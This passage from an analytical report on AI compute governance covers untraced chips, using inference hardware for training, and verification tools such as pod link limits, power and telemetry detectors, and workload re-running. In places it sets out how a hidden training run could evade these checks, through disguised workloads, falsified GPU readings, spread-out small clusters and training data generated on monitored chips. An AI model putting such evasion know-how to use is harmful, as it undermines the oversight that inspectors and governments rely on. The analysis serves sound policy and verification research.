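H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI considers most accurate for training, understate what old chips can do for one user. An A100 has 32% of an H100's arithmetic speed, but the 80 GB version holds as much data as a standard H100 and reads it at about 60% of the speed, by Nvidia's specifications. It can therefore run gpt-oss-120b, the OpenAI model from the earlier example. If the A100 reached the same fraction of its theoretical maximum as the H100, a single agent would get about 120 tokens a second instead of 200.

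The V100 has about an eighth of an H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Its larger version has 32 GB of memory, which it reads nearly as fast as an RTX 4090 reads its own. It could hold Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B and run it, though more slowly than the RTX 4090. However, current software often relies on features that the V100 lacks. A private user would therefore find a V100 somewhat less useful than a gaming card, and an A100 somewhat less useful than an H100.

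Old chips fall much further behind newer racks of closely linked chips when serving many users at once, so a company that sells access to agents has good reason to get rid of its A100s.

The memory limit in MIRI's treaty covers older chips better than a limit on arithmetic speed would. Seventeen A100s with 80 GB each exceed the 1,280 GB limit and so count as a covered cluster, though they have the arithmetic speed of only about five H100s. Under a limit on speed alone, an owner could keep fifty A100s unregistered.

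### Share of the total against absolute numbers

Some people think older and untraced chips don't matter because new chips add so much more computing power. Sales growth supports this view. The computing power that chipmakers sell has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate, chips more than *t* years old would make up 1/2.5^*t* of all the computing power ever sold, which is 16% for chips older than two years, 6% for those older than three, and under 3% for those older than four. Epoch AI similarly says that the last two years of shipments would be a large majority of the stock even if no chip ever wore out.

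MIRI replies that the absolute number of unmonitored chips is what matters. A group's ability to fine-tune a model or run a hacking agent depends on the chips it has, and does not fall when Google buys another million. Under a treaty, the comparison with new production would also become irrelevant, because every new chip would go to a monitored site. Only the chips outside those sites could be used to break the rules without inspectors nearby.

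For a treaty, MIRI is right. The untraced share of chips can also stay small while the number of untraced chips grows. If a million H100-equivalents were unaccounted for at the end of 2025 and the proportion has stayed the same, about 2.6 million are unaccounted for now. Each year of waiting would leave governments with more untraced hardware to find, even if their records got no worse.

The swamping argument is stronger when there is no treaty and the worry is ordinary hacking. Defenders who control most of the world's compute can search their software for flaws far more thoroughly than attackers with a few thousand old chips. This advantage matters less against the harms the treaty is meant to prevent, because those need to happen only once.

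These are the main groups of hardware that a register would struggle to cover. They overlap, so they can't simply be added up.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 0.3 to 1.6 million | Needs China's cooperation |
| Accelerators with no known owner at the end of 2025 | Around 1 million | Some will be smuggled chips |
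| A100s, from the two-year illustration above | 0.5 million | Mostly in known data centres until resold |
| Gaming cards with about 24 GB or more | 3 to 9 million | Private homes, and many owners |

Gaming cards are the largest group, but they are also the most scattered, and each can run only a fairly small model. There are fewer accelerators, but each is more dangerous, since a single server can run the strongest open-weight models. A government with limited resources should look for accelerators first. It would also have better leads on them, because they were originally sold to businesses and the sellers kept invoices.

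### Agents on a few companies' servers

Nobody needs to search for the hardware that runs most of the strongest agents. Agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models run on servers rented by the developer or on those of a cloud partner such as Microsoft or Amazon, and the company running the service knows which account is paying.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five largest developers were using at the end of 2025. Its median estimates are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for xAI, which Epoch AI now calls SpaceXAI. The total is 6.1 million, or 38% of the estimated 16 million running at the time.

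Only part of that served customers. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, so about 870,000 H100-equivalents were running its products. If Anthropic divided its compute at the end of the year as it did in the first half, according to its accounts, around 580,000 were serving its users. Together they used about 1.5 million H100-equivalents to serve customers, 9% of the compute that was running. The cloud companies' own services for OpenAI and Anthropic models might add as much as 5 percentage points. These figures include ordinary chat as well as agents, so agents used less.

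The hardware in the "everyone else" row of the first table has more than twice the raw computing power needed to meet that demand, and the world's gaming cards might too. But if governments restricted the large companies' servers, three things would keep most of the demand from moving to this other hardware.

Users couldn't take the closed models with them and would have to switch to weaker open-weight ones.

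Scattered hardware is also inefficient for a large service. A provider saves much work by sending each request to a machine that already holds the agent's context, and SemiAnalysis notes that machines must pass stored context to each other quickly. A person running a few agents on one computer avoids this problem, but a firm running ten thousand agents on borrowed gaming cards would face it constantly.

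Neoclouds are also companies with offices, bank accounts and a few large customers, so a government could apply the same restrictions to them. According to Epoch AI, American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips outside China, already subject to end-use restrictions and screening against sanctions lists. Extending these checks to the identity of anyone who rents an eight-chip server for a month seems feasible, and would be much easier than checking who is behind every small request to a model. The cloud provider would know who the customer was, but usually not what the customer was running.

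Restricting hosted services would greatly reduce the total number of agents, mostly by stopping businesses that obey the law. It would do little to stop a group that needs twenty agents and can run them on one server of its own. The best reason for customer checks is that they cover the strongest models, which such a group can't download.

Hosted services may become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. In its illustration, the world's compute triples each year while theirs quadruples, which raises their share from 20% to 40% in two and a half years. A larger part of the world's agents would then run where the two companies can check on customers. But total compute would have grown about fifteenfold, so the compute outside the two companies would still be nearly twelve times what it is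 now.

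## Whether inference hardware can be kept from training use

Gaming cards, old accelerators and single rented servers are rarely used to train large models. A regime that restricts only training could ignore them, and much larger inference sites too, if they were useless for making a dangerous model. It was fair to assume so when training meant one long calculation in one building. That assumption is weaker now because much of training consists of running a model, and developers have learned to split the rest among distant machines.

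### Running a model in order to train it

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its attempts in one step, and the software adjusts the weights in another. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight. Learning from it takes about six, because the software runs the token forward through the network again and then makes a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). If the software trains on every attempt once, writing the attempts accounts for about a quarter of the operations.

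Writing attempts takes a larger share of chip time than of computation, because chips run far below their peak speed during writing. Suppose they run at a tenth of peak speed when the model writes attempts and at a quarter when it learns from them. Writing then takes 45% of the chip time, or 77% if the developer trains the model on only one attempt in four. These shares are illustrative, since developers rarely publish the real ones.

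In reinforcement learning, the servers that generate a model's attempts at problems don't need fast links between them. Each server needs a recent copy of the weights and sends back text. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, split the work this way in May 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. Outside contributors' GPUs generated the attempts, and a central cluster adjusted the weights. A developer who wanted to hide a training run could likewise move a large part of it onto machines that seem to be serving customers.

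### Repeated amplification and distillation

Ord describes how a developer might use inference to improve a model repeatedly. The developer first gives a model much more inference compute than usual so that it performs better, which he calls amplification. The developer then trains a new model to give those better answers without the extra compute, a step called distillation, and repeats the process with the new model.

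AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, starting from an untrained network. In each round, two copies of the network played 25,000 games against each other, both using a search through possible moves. DeepMind then trained the network to choose the moves that the search had favoured and to predict the winner. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. Ord calculates that it went through about 1,160 rounds in 40 days before it stopped improving.

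Leela Zero, an open-source program begun in 2017, copied AlphaGo Zero's method. Volunteers' home computers generated the self-play games, and a central server trained the network on them. That division of labour would suit anyone with many scattered gaming cards and one small cluster.

Ord doubts that the method will carry over easily to language models. Distillation might stop helping after a few rounds or need a larger model each time. The rounds might take too long, or the engineering might take years. He adds that the method may work only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, just as the rules of Go determine who has won. Nobody had visibly succeeded with language models when he wrote in October 2025, which he thought "should give pause". OpenAI had reportedly trained o3 on data from many runs of o1, but that would be a single round.

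Grok 4 is another reason for doubt. xAI reportedly used a great deal of compute on its reinforcement learning, but Ord saw no great improvement in performance, and he suspects that reinforcement learning at this scale is extremely inefficient. Inference hardware can therefore do a large share of training without producing a much better model. The main unknown in deciding whether that hardware matters is how much it improves the model.

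### Training spread over the internet

The step that adjusts the weights is harder to spread across locations. Usually, several groups of chips each process different text and exchange gradients after every batch. The gradients consist of one number for each weight, specifying how that weight should change.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews two ways of cutting the traffic between groups of chips during training. The first is to let each group train alone for many batches before it shares its changes. A model with 150 million weights did about as well as with normal training when the groups shared only every 500 batches, and one with 1.1 billion did slightly worse when they shared every 125. The second is to compress the gradients, which researchers did by a factor of 117 in a fine-tuning experiment. Scher and Thiergart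 think the two methods together could probably cut traffic 10,000-fold, though they acknowledge that multiplying the two savings is imprecise.

Larger runs have followed. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, finished in November 2024, had 10 billion weights and used H100 servers in several countries. In March 2026 the developers of Covenant-72B reported what they called the largest run of this kind, in which participants connected over the ordinary internet trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The participants used data-centre GPUs, not gaming cards. The developers said the model performed about as well as centrally trained models with similar compute, which puts it near the better open models of 2023.

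At six operations per weight per token, training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about a thousandth of Grok 4's total and a sixth of DeepSeek-V3's, which may reassure a government worried only about frontier models. But it is also nearly half of the 10^24 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training, and almost fifty times the amount at which a developer would have to declare a training run.

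Training across scattered sites also weakens the argument for ignoring small clusters. Sixty-three clusters of sixteen H100s have about as much computing power as the thousand-chip cluster that could finish a banned run in 12 days at full speed. The scattered clusters would be slower in practice, but Scher and Thiergart think a state determined to cheat could easily tolerate a penalty of, say, 30%. They expect that monitoring will have to cover sites with hundreds or low thousands of chips.

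Pooled gaming cards would be a worse problem, because checking them would require intruding on private homes. Cryptocurrency miners have already pooled consumer hardware on a large scale. Scher and Thiergart expect that whistleblowers or intelligence services would notice a large attempt to do the same for AI. That seems right for a project that recruits the public, but less so for a company that buys the cards itself.

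### Slowing the links between chips

The most developed proposal for keeping inference hardware out of large training runs is to slow the links between groups of chips, because chips must exchange large gradients during training. In 2024, RAND researchers led by Gabriel Kulp suggested that manufacturers build chips with fast links only to a fixed set of other chips. Scher and Thiergart propose getting the same effect with networking equipment. Inspectors would divide a site into "pods" of, for example, 128 H100s. Chips could exchange data quickly within a pod but only very slowly with anything outside it.

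Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, shows how much more bandwidth training needs than inference. During training, each pod finishes a batch every 6.2 seconds and has to send about 810 GB of gradients, which requires 131 GB/s. A pod that only runs the model needs to move at most 85 KB/s of text, about 1.5 million times less. If training can cut its communication 10,000-fold, it needs about 13 MB/s, still roughly 150 times more than inference. One proposal is to limit each pod to 125 KB/s, or 1 megabit per second, in each direction. This would leave enough bandwidth for text, but training across pods would take about a hundred times longer, even with the 10,000-fold saving.

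They also tested the limit against another way of splitting the work, in which each pod holds some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to the next. A chain of 128 pods would process 12.5 tokens a second. Even with a hundredfold improvement from compression, the chain would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training run.

The limit would hamper permitted work. Loading Llama's weights through it would take 75 days, so inspectors would have to open a faster connection, perhaps every 48 hours. Generating images or video might become impossible. An agent's session would have to stay in one pod, because an average session with gpt-oss-120b stores 1 GB of context, which would take more than two hours to move to another pod. Inspectors would also need to make sure nobody had hidden a radio in the pod. Scher and Thiergart suggest metal enclosures that block signals.

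The limit has two more serious weaknesses. First, it doesn't prevent training inside a pod. At full speed, 128 H100s perform 10^23 FLOP in nine days, enough to break MIRI's limit on post-training, and 10^24 in three months. At Denain and Wu's more realistic rates, 10^23 FLOP would take four to nine weeks. Smaller pods would help, since a single eight-chip server would need at least 146 days to perform 10^23 FLOP. Second, the most efficient inference machines are getting larger. A 72-chip Nvidia Blackwell rack is already faster at arithmetic than 128 H100s, and breaking it into small pods would give up much of the efficiency that makes it worth buying.

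The link limit also doesn't stop a pod from producing training data. At the speeds Scher and Thiergart use, a pod running Llama generates about 8,000 tokens a second, or nearly 700 million a day, and sending them out takes 17 KB/s. They acknowledge that if most of the cost of training came from generating good synthetic data, link limits might not slow training much.

The slow connection would be a real obstacle to repeated distillation, though. If each pod can load new weights only every 48 hours, 1,160 rounds like AlphaGo Zero's would take more than six years. A language model might need far fewer rounds, and a pod that trained its own small model wouldn't have to wait for new weights.

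Scher and Thiergart rated the approach highly feasible within two years, using mostly existing technology. It would work on A100s as well as on new chips, because the restriction is in the cables and switches. It isn't practical for a gaming card at home, because the owner would have to accept an internet connection hundreds of times slower than usual.

### Recognising training from power and network traffic

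Training and inference leave different physical traces. Chips in a large training run compute together and then pause to exchange gradients about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls with them. A busy inference service handles many unrelated requests, so its power use has no such regular pattern.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this beat even as its pace drifts. It needs only a power meter that takes two readings a second, which an inspector could clamp onto a site's supply cable. On simulated data, it caught at least 96% of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with a 1% false alarm rate. Of the eight ways they tried to hide a run, only varying the amount of work in each step widely was effective. The strongest form of this method hid the run in up to 73% of five-minute observations,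 but over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale tests, the method also required 93–267% more compute to train the model equally well.

These results are encouraging for a regime aimed at large runs, although Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre. The results don't cover smaller jobs. In the simulation, both innocent and guilty sites run several small training and fine-tuning jobs that together use a tenth of peak power, and the detector looks for a run that uses the other nine-tenths. A fine-tuning job on sixteen chips in a large inference site would be part of the background.

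Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used the power draw of a single H200 to distinguish training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. A version designed to resist disguises caught at least 99% of training runs for three of the four disguises he tested.

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia's software reports once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use. From 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, their classifier learned to identify training with 98.2% accuracy, and it wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. They then devised 20 families of methods for disguising training and tested the classifier on each family without having shown it that family before. It caught over 90% of the runs in fifteen families. In the hardest cases, its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

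Rahman and Tajdari's study is unusual in including gaming cards. The classifier did well on a card once it had been trained on examples from the same card model, but versions trained on gaming cards often got fewer than half of the cases right on data-centre chips. Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 provides these readings, but whoever controls the machine can send false ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume hardware that protects the readings from tampering, and existing chips in private hands don't have that protection.

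Network traffic can also help show whether hardware is being used for training. *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains that data centres usually have one network for outside connections and storage and a separate, faster one for traffic between accelerators, which training uses heavily. But inference also uses the faster network when a large model is split over many chips, so heavy traffic there isn't proof of training.

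Scher and Thiergart worried in 2024 that a state could fool such classifiers with little sacrifice, for instance by making training 20% slower. They propose letting inspectors briefly read the code while the site runs an approved model, and record the power use and traffic as a signature. Later, the inspectors would only check that the readings still match. This limits the ways to cheat, but it exposes some of a company's most valuable secrets to foreign inspectors.

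A classifier that distinguishes training from inference cannot separate inference for customers from inference that generates training data for the next model, because the chips are doing the same thing. Of the runs Rahman and Tajdari tested, the closest to reinforcement learning were disguised runs that mixed training with inference. A machine that only generated attempts at reinforcement learning tasks and sent them elsewhere for training would be correctly classified as doing inference.

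### Re-running declared work

Inspectors could instead check what a site computed. The operator would keep a register of its workloads, including the code, data and intermediate versions of each model. Inspectors would repeat small, randomly chosen pieces in a data centre that both sides trust and compare the results. If the verified work accounts for nearly all the hours the chips were running, too little time remains for a secret training run.

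The accounting is inexact because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run declared as 10^25 FLOP might take 1.5 × 10^25. An operator could declare the larger figure, avoid the repetition and use the spare capacity for something else. The trusted data centre also doesn't exist yet, and Scher and Thiergart estimated that re-running would take one to five years to develop.

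*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) places this technique in a larger system with six layers. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with considerable redundancy, but that cheats could probably get around the technical layers until research has advanced a good deal. It covers the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months, and doesn't claim that the system would detect a violation on a few dozen chips.

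Unlike the other methods here, re-running can show what a model wrote as well as that it was running. An inspector who knew this could look for the same text in a later model's training data. Two papers propose partial versions of this check. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that records everything passing between a cluster and the outside world. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests running AI-text detectors on training data where the rules limit synthetic text. Neither would help if a company generated the data on monitored chips and trained on hidden ones.

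### Servers that can only run models

Inspectors' work would be simplest if inference hardware couldn't train models at all. Several companies, including Groq and Amazon, already sell chips designed for inference. But at least one programmer has shown that Amazon's chip, Inferentia, can be made to train, and Scher and Thiergart think future chips would have to be deliberately designed to train poorly. They estimate that developing such chips would take at least two years, and that replacing enough of the world's existing chips to matter would take more time after that.

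Limiting chips to low-precision number formats wouldn't be enough to prevent training. Training usually uses 16-bit numbers, while inference often needs only 8 or 4 bits, according to *AI Accelerators for Large Language Model Inference* (2025). But DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit arithmetic.

A server could also be limited to software that an international authority had approved, such as a particular model on a particular machine. A secure processor beside the AI chip would enforce this limit, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips. The limit would prevent training on those servers, though the approved model could still generate training data.

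Until such equipment exists, the main tool is inspection visits to data centres. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, these visits can be done now, but they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

| Method | Readiness | Older data-centre chips | Gaming cards in homes | Detects data written for a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow links between pods | Under two years, estimated in 2024 | Yes | No | No |
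| Power meter on the building | Simulation only | Yes, in large synchronised runs | No | No |
| The GPU's own readings | Tested on nine GPU types, but needs tamper-proofing | Yes, if inspectors can trust the readings | Tested, but the owner can falsify them | No |
| Re-running declared work | One to five years, estimated in 2024 | Possibly, with outside sensors | No | Possibly, by tracing the text |
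| Inference-only chips | At least two years, plus production | No, except by replacement | No | No |
| Approved software only | One to three years, estimated in 2024 | Possibly, in sealed cases | No | No |
| Inspectors on site | Now | Yes | No | Only with access to code and data |

The methods work best on large sites that their owners have declared. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to be able to prevent violations at such sites, since they can cut the power if all else fails. The 2,000-chip firm from the earlier example could therefore keep serving customers, but it would need slow links between small pods, and someone would have to check them.

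### Nvidia's H20 and the export rules

American export controls have already tried to separate training from inference by limiting what a chip can do. The rules of October 2022 restricted sales to China of chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's computing speed but had slower links. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them, which shows that engineers can work around somewhat slower links. But the reduction was mild, from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s between chips, so this is weak evidence about a limit as severe as Scher and Thiergart's.

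In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped its link-speed test for chips and limited computing speed instead, both in total and relative to the chip's size. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall just below the limits. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, 15% of an H100's speed, which makes it a poor chip for training large models. But it has 96 GB of memory, more than a standard H100, and a memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s, about a fifth higher. Because memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can generate text, one agent using gpt-oss-120b could run faster on an H20 than on an H100. The H20 would be slower at processing long new documents, which depends more on computing speed.

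The US government closed this gap and then partly reopened it. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia took a $4.5bn charge. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip.

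That December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a 25% share. A Commerce Department rule in January 2026 set up case-by-case review for chips below certain limits on computing speed and memory bandwidth, including the H200. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's arithmetic speed and a fifth more memory bandwidth, so it is good at both training and inference. In February Nvidia reported that it had not yet earned any revenue from these sales.

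The decision to allow the H200 was mainly about trade and influence, so it doesn't show that the technical distinction between training and inference chips had failed. The H20 is better evidence, because a limit designed to slow training still allowed a chip well suited to running agents. The H20 is also useful for reinforcement learning, a newer form of training, because a developer can use H20s to generate the attempts and a smaller number of faster chips to update the weights. To make a chip useless for both steps, a rule would also have to limit its memory bandwidth, which would make it a poor chip for the inference that a training-only regime is supposed to allow.

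## Whether the hardware a regime must cover grows with time

To cover every cluster capable of something dangerous, a regime must decide how small such a cluster could be. That size falls each year because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. A government that begins by monitoring a few giant data centres may eventually have to look for single servers. How soon that happens depends on how fast methods improve, which researchers can estimate only roughly.

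### The claim as a formula

Scher and Thiergart state the claim for training. Since algorithms and chips both improve, they argue, the compute under monitoring has to expand, or begin large, if inspectors are to keep detecting runs that reach a given capability. For a fixed capability and a fixed length of training run, the arithmetic is:

size to watch after *t* years = starting size / *g*^*t*

Here *g* is the yearly efficiency gain, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today, which is about enough to perform Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in two months at full speed. If *g* is 3, 33,000 are enough after one year and 11,000 after two. The number needed falls below 10,000 after 2.1 years and reaches 16 after eight.

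Faster chips don't change this result, because an H100-equivalent measures speed, but they do lower the price. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computing speed per dollar improves about 1.3 times a year. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and at that rate the same speed would cost about $60,000 eight years later.

The formula also assumes that nobody takes longer over the run than the original developer did, but a group in hiding can. If it spends a year on a run that took the developer two months, it needs a sixth of the hardware. At a gain of 6 a year, other people's research reduces the hardware needed by the same factor in a year.

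Limits written in FLOP weaken over time in the same way. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at their 10^24 limit to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time a treaty takes effect. They published the draft about a year ago. At a gain of 3 since then, a 10^24 run would now match a 3 × 10^24 run from that time, the size of DeepSeek-V3's. At a gain of 6, it would match gpt-oss-120b, at about 5 × 10^24. With inspectors' approval, the treaty would now allow models about as good as some it originally ruled out.

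### How quickly training gets more efficient

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early estimate from OpenAI, found that training a network to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times fewer operations by 2019. Efficiency therefore improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

The figure of 3 in the example comes from 2024 work by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, which used data from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, not the gains from reinforcement learning and other post-training.

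Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and a broader measure of ability. They put 179 models on one scale, using scores from 38 benchmarks. To separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs, they estimated how much extra compute improves ability when the method stays the same. They based this estimate on three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same method. They credited better methods with any improvement that extra compute couldn't explain.

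The central estimate is a gain of 6, but the range is 1 to 50, largely because the estimate depends on only twelve Llama models. The estimated gain is 4 using only the Llama 2 models and 20 using only the Llama 3.1 models.

Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft treaty, got much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He estimated how quickly the training compute other developers need to match a given score falls once somebody has reached it. For a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index, he measured how fast the least training compute used to reach each one fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was a factor of 16 a year, and an average using his own weights gave 57, which he rounds to 60.

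Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, took roughly a tenth as much compute to train and scored higher. Its training compute, 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, was below the threshold of MIRI's proposed ban, while the older model's was well above it. But the newer model writes many more tokens per answer, which makes it more expensive to use, so inference uses some of the compute saved in training.

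Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that the method was unreliable because, under some reasonable choices of data, the gains for individual scores ranged from about 1.2 to over 19,000. He added that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models use less training compute by using more inference compute. Scher repeated the calculation without two models that Shah suspected of distorting the results, and the median stayed at 16 while the weighted average fell to 44.

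They disagreed less than this suggests. Shah agreed that 3 was too low for catching up. Asked in effect to forecast the next year, Scher chose a gain of 20 and Shah one of about 13, though Shah thought a forecast based on benchmark scores would overstate real progress. (Artificial Analysis has since revised its index, so current scores don't settle who was closer.)

| Estimate | Yearly gain | What it measures |
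|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 | Image recognition, 2012–2019 |
| The 2024 figure that Scher and Thiergart use | 3 | Pre-training only, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6, from 1 to 50 | The most capable models, leaving out distilled ones |
| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* | 10, probably from 2 to 50 | One researcher's best guess for all training, February 2026 |
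| Scher | 16 to 60 | Catching up with a score that another model has reached |

Catching up is probably faster than advancing the frontier because followers can train on the leader's outputs and already know that the goal is reachable. The rate a regime should assume therefore depends on when it acts. Governments should plan for something like Scher's figures if somebody has already built the dangerous model, but the slower estimates are more suitable if a treaty stops development before then, because followers would have no such model to train on.

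The formula also becomes less reliable the further it is extrapolated, because it assumes the same gain at every scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. At 10^15 FLOP the transformer reached the same result with about 6 times less compute, and at 3 × 10^16 with 26 times less. If better methods generally save more on large runs, the gain will slow as the required cluster shrinks, and the cluster will take longer than eight years to shrink to sixteen chips. But the experiment is weak evidence about real models, because it used at most 10^18 FLOP, ten thousand times less than the smallest run MIRI's treaty would monitor.

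Some tasks may also require a minimum model size. Ruiloba Portilla cites a study that found a critical size below which a model can't learn rare and complex tasks, however much data it is trained on.

### What inspectors can find as clusters shrink

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks: stopping known facilities from breaking the rules, bringing new chips into monitored facilities, and finding undeclared existing chips. They ask how each task changes as the cluster needed for a violation gets smaller.

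A regime can still manage known facilities, because inspectors can always cut the power. A lower threshold would add sites and raise costs, but cutting the power would still work.

New chips are also manageable because few companies make them and only three produce the high-bandwidth memory they need. An authority can track each chip from the factory, whatever the size of the cluster it ends up in. If thresholds fall low enough, somebody might build a secret chip factory, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to be bigger and easier to find than the clusters inspectors would be looking for by then.

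Finding hidden chips is the first task to fail, because smaller buildings show weaker signs of containing them. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, although the chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building looks odd from above.

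Air-cooled chillers are enough to cool 1,000 chips, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same equipment. For 100 chips, ordinary packaged air conditioning is enough, which 43% of American commercial buildings have.

Electricity records have the same problem. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out to a power company, but bitcoin mines, smelters and paper mills have loads like that too. A steady 1 megawatt could be a cold-storage warehouse, and 100 kilowatts could be any of millions of businesses. An owner who generates power on site avoids the records.

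The table applies the formula to the 100,000-chip example and compares the results with what Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can detect if nobody is trying to hide.

| Size to watch | Gain of 3 | Gain of 6 | Gain of 16 | What outsiders can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years | Most sites, mainly by satellite |
| 1,000 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | Few, since the cooling looks ordinary |
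| 100 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.5 years | No distinctive outward sign |
| 16 | 8.0 years | 4.9 years | 3.2 years | Not assessed |

At Scher's upper figure of a 60-fold gain per year, the size would fall to 10,000 in under seven months and to 16 in just over two years. Even at a threefold gain per year, it would fall below the range where satellites work well in little more than two years, about as long as a large treaty might take to negotiate.

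Concealment makes this harder. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Newer chips also make hiding easier. By the figures given earlier, Nvidia's B200 does roughly 1.7 times as much computation per watt as the H100, so a 10-megawatt site could match the speed of about 17,000 H100s. But the 10,000-chip detection limit rests on one open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

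Good tracking of new chips would make governments' job somewhat easier. If every new chip is tracked, they need to find hidden clusters only once, when the treaty begins. Any cluster they miss gets no larger, but it does become more useful. In the example, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s is large enough after 4.2 years at a gain of 3. Many of its chips may have failed by then, since Epoch AI puts their typical life at three to six years. At a gain of 16, it is large enough after only 1.7 years, when most of the chips would still be working.

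A regime can also start at the bottom of the table, as MIRI's treaty does with its line at sixteen H100-equivalents. That avoids lowering the line from 10,000 in stages, but sixteen won't stay low enough either. Sixteen H100s need two years at full speed to perform 10^24 FLOP. After one year at a gain of 3, reaching the same ability would take them eight months, and at a gain of 6 it would take four. To restore the two-year margin, the treaty would have to lower its line to about five chips at a gain of 3, or three at a gain of 6.

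After two to four years at these rates, the threshold would fall to the speed of a single gaming card, about 0.3 of an H100, though the card's small memory would still limit what it could train. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer GPUs and ordinary processors from their analysis, but note that a falling threshold would eventually cover consumer GPUs. Their conclusion that the other two tasks stay manageable therefore holds only for AI accelerators, and cutting the power to every home with a gaming card would be impossible.

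### The same calculation for running a model

The cost of getting a fixed result from a finished model is also falling, and estimates of how fast vary just as widely. Ruiloba Portilla calculated the cost of running the whole Artificial Analysis index with the cheapest model that reached each of several scores, and found that it fell by a median factor of 73 a year. Weighting the scores by statistical precision raised the factor to 32,000, mostly because of one band of scores that began with o1, an expensive early reasoning model. Without that band, the weighted factor was 27.

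*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a much slower decline. It combined prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on tests of science, mathematics and programming. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The price fell faster for higher scores, by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of science scores and 1.7 in the lowest.

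Their figures are lower than older estimates partly because they count every token a model uses. A reasoning model can have a low price per token and still be expensive, as in the Qwen example.

A fall in price isn't the same as a fall in the hardware needed. Prices also drop when chips get cheaper or when competition forces providers to accept smaller profits. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects by looking only at open-weight models, which any company can host, and dividing by the improvement in hardware. That left a gain of about 3 a year from better methods. (*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum review, lists this figure beside two similar estimates, but Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running models, whereas Epoch AI's older figure of 3 is about training them.)

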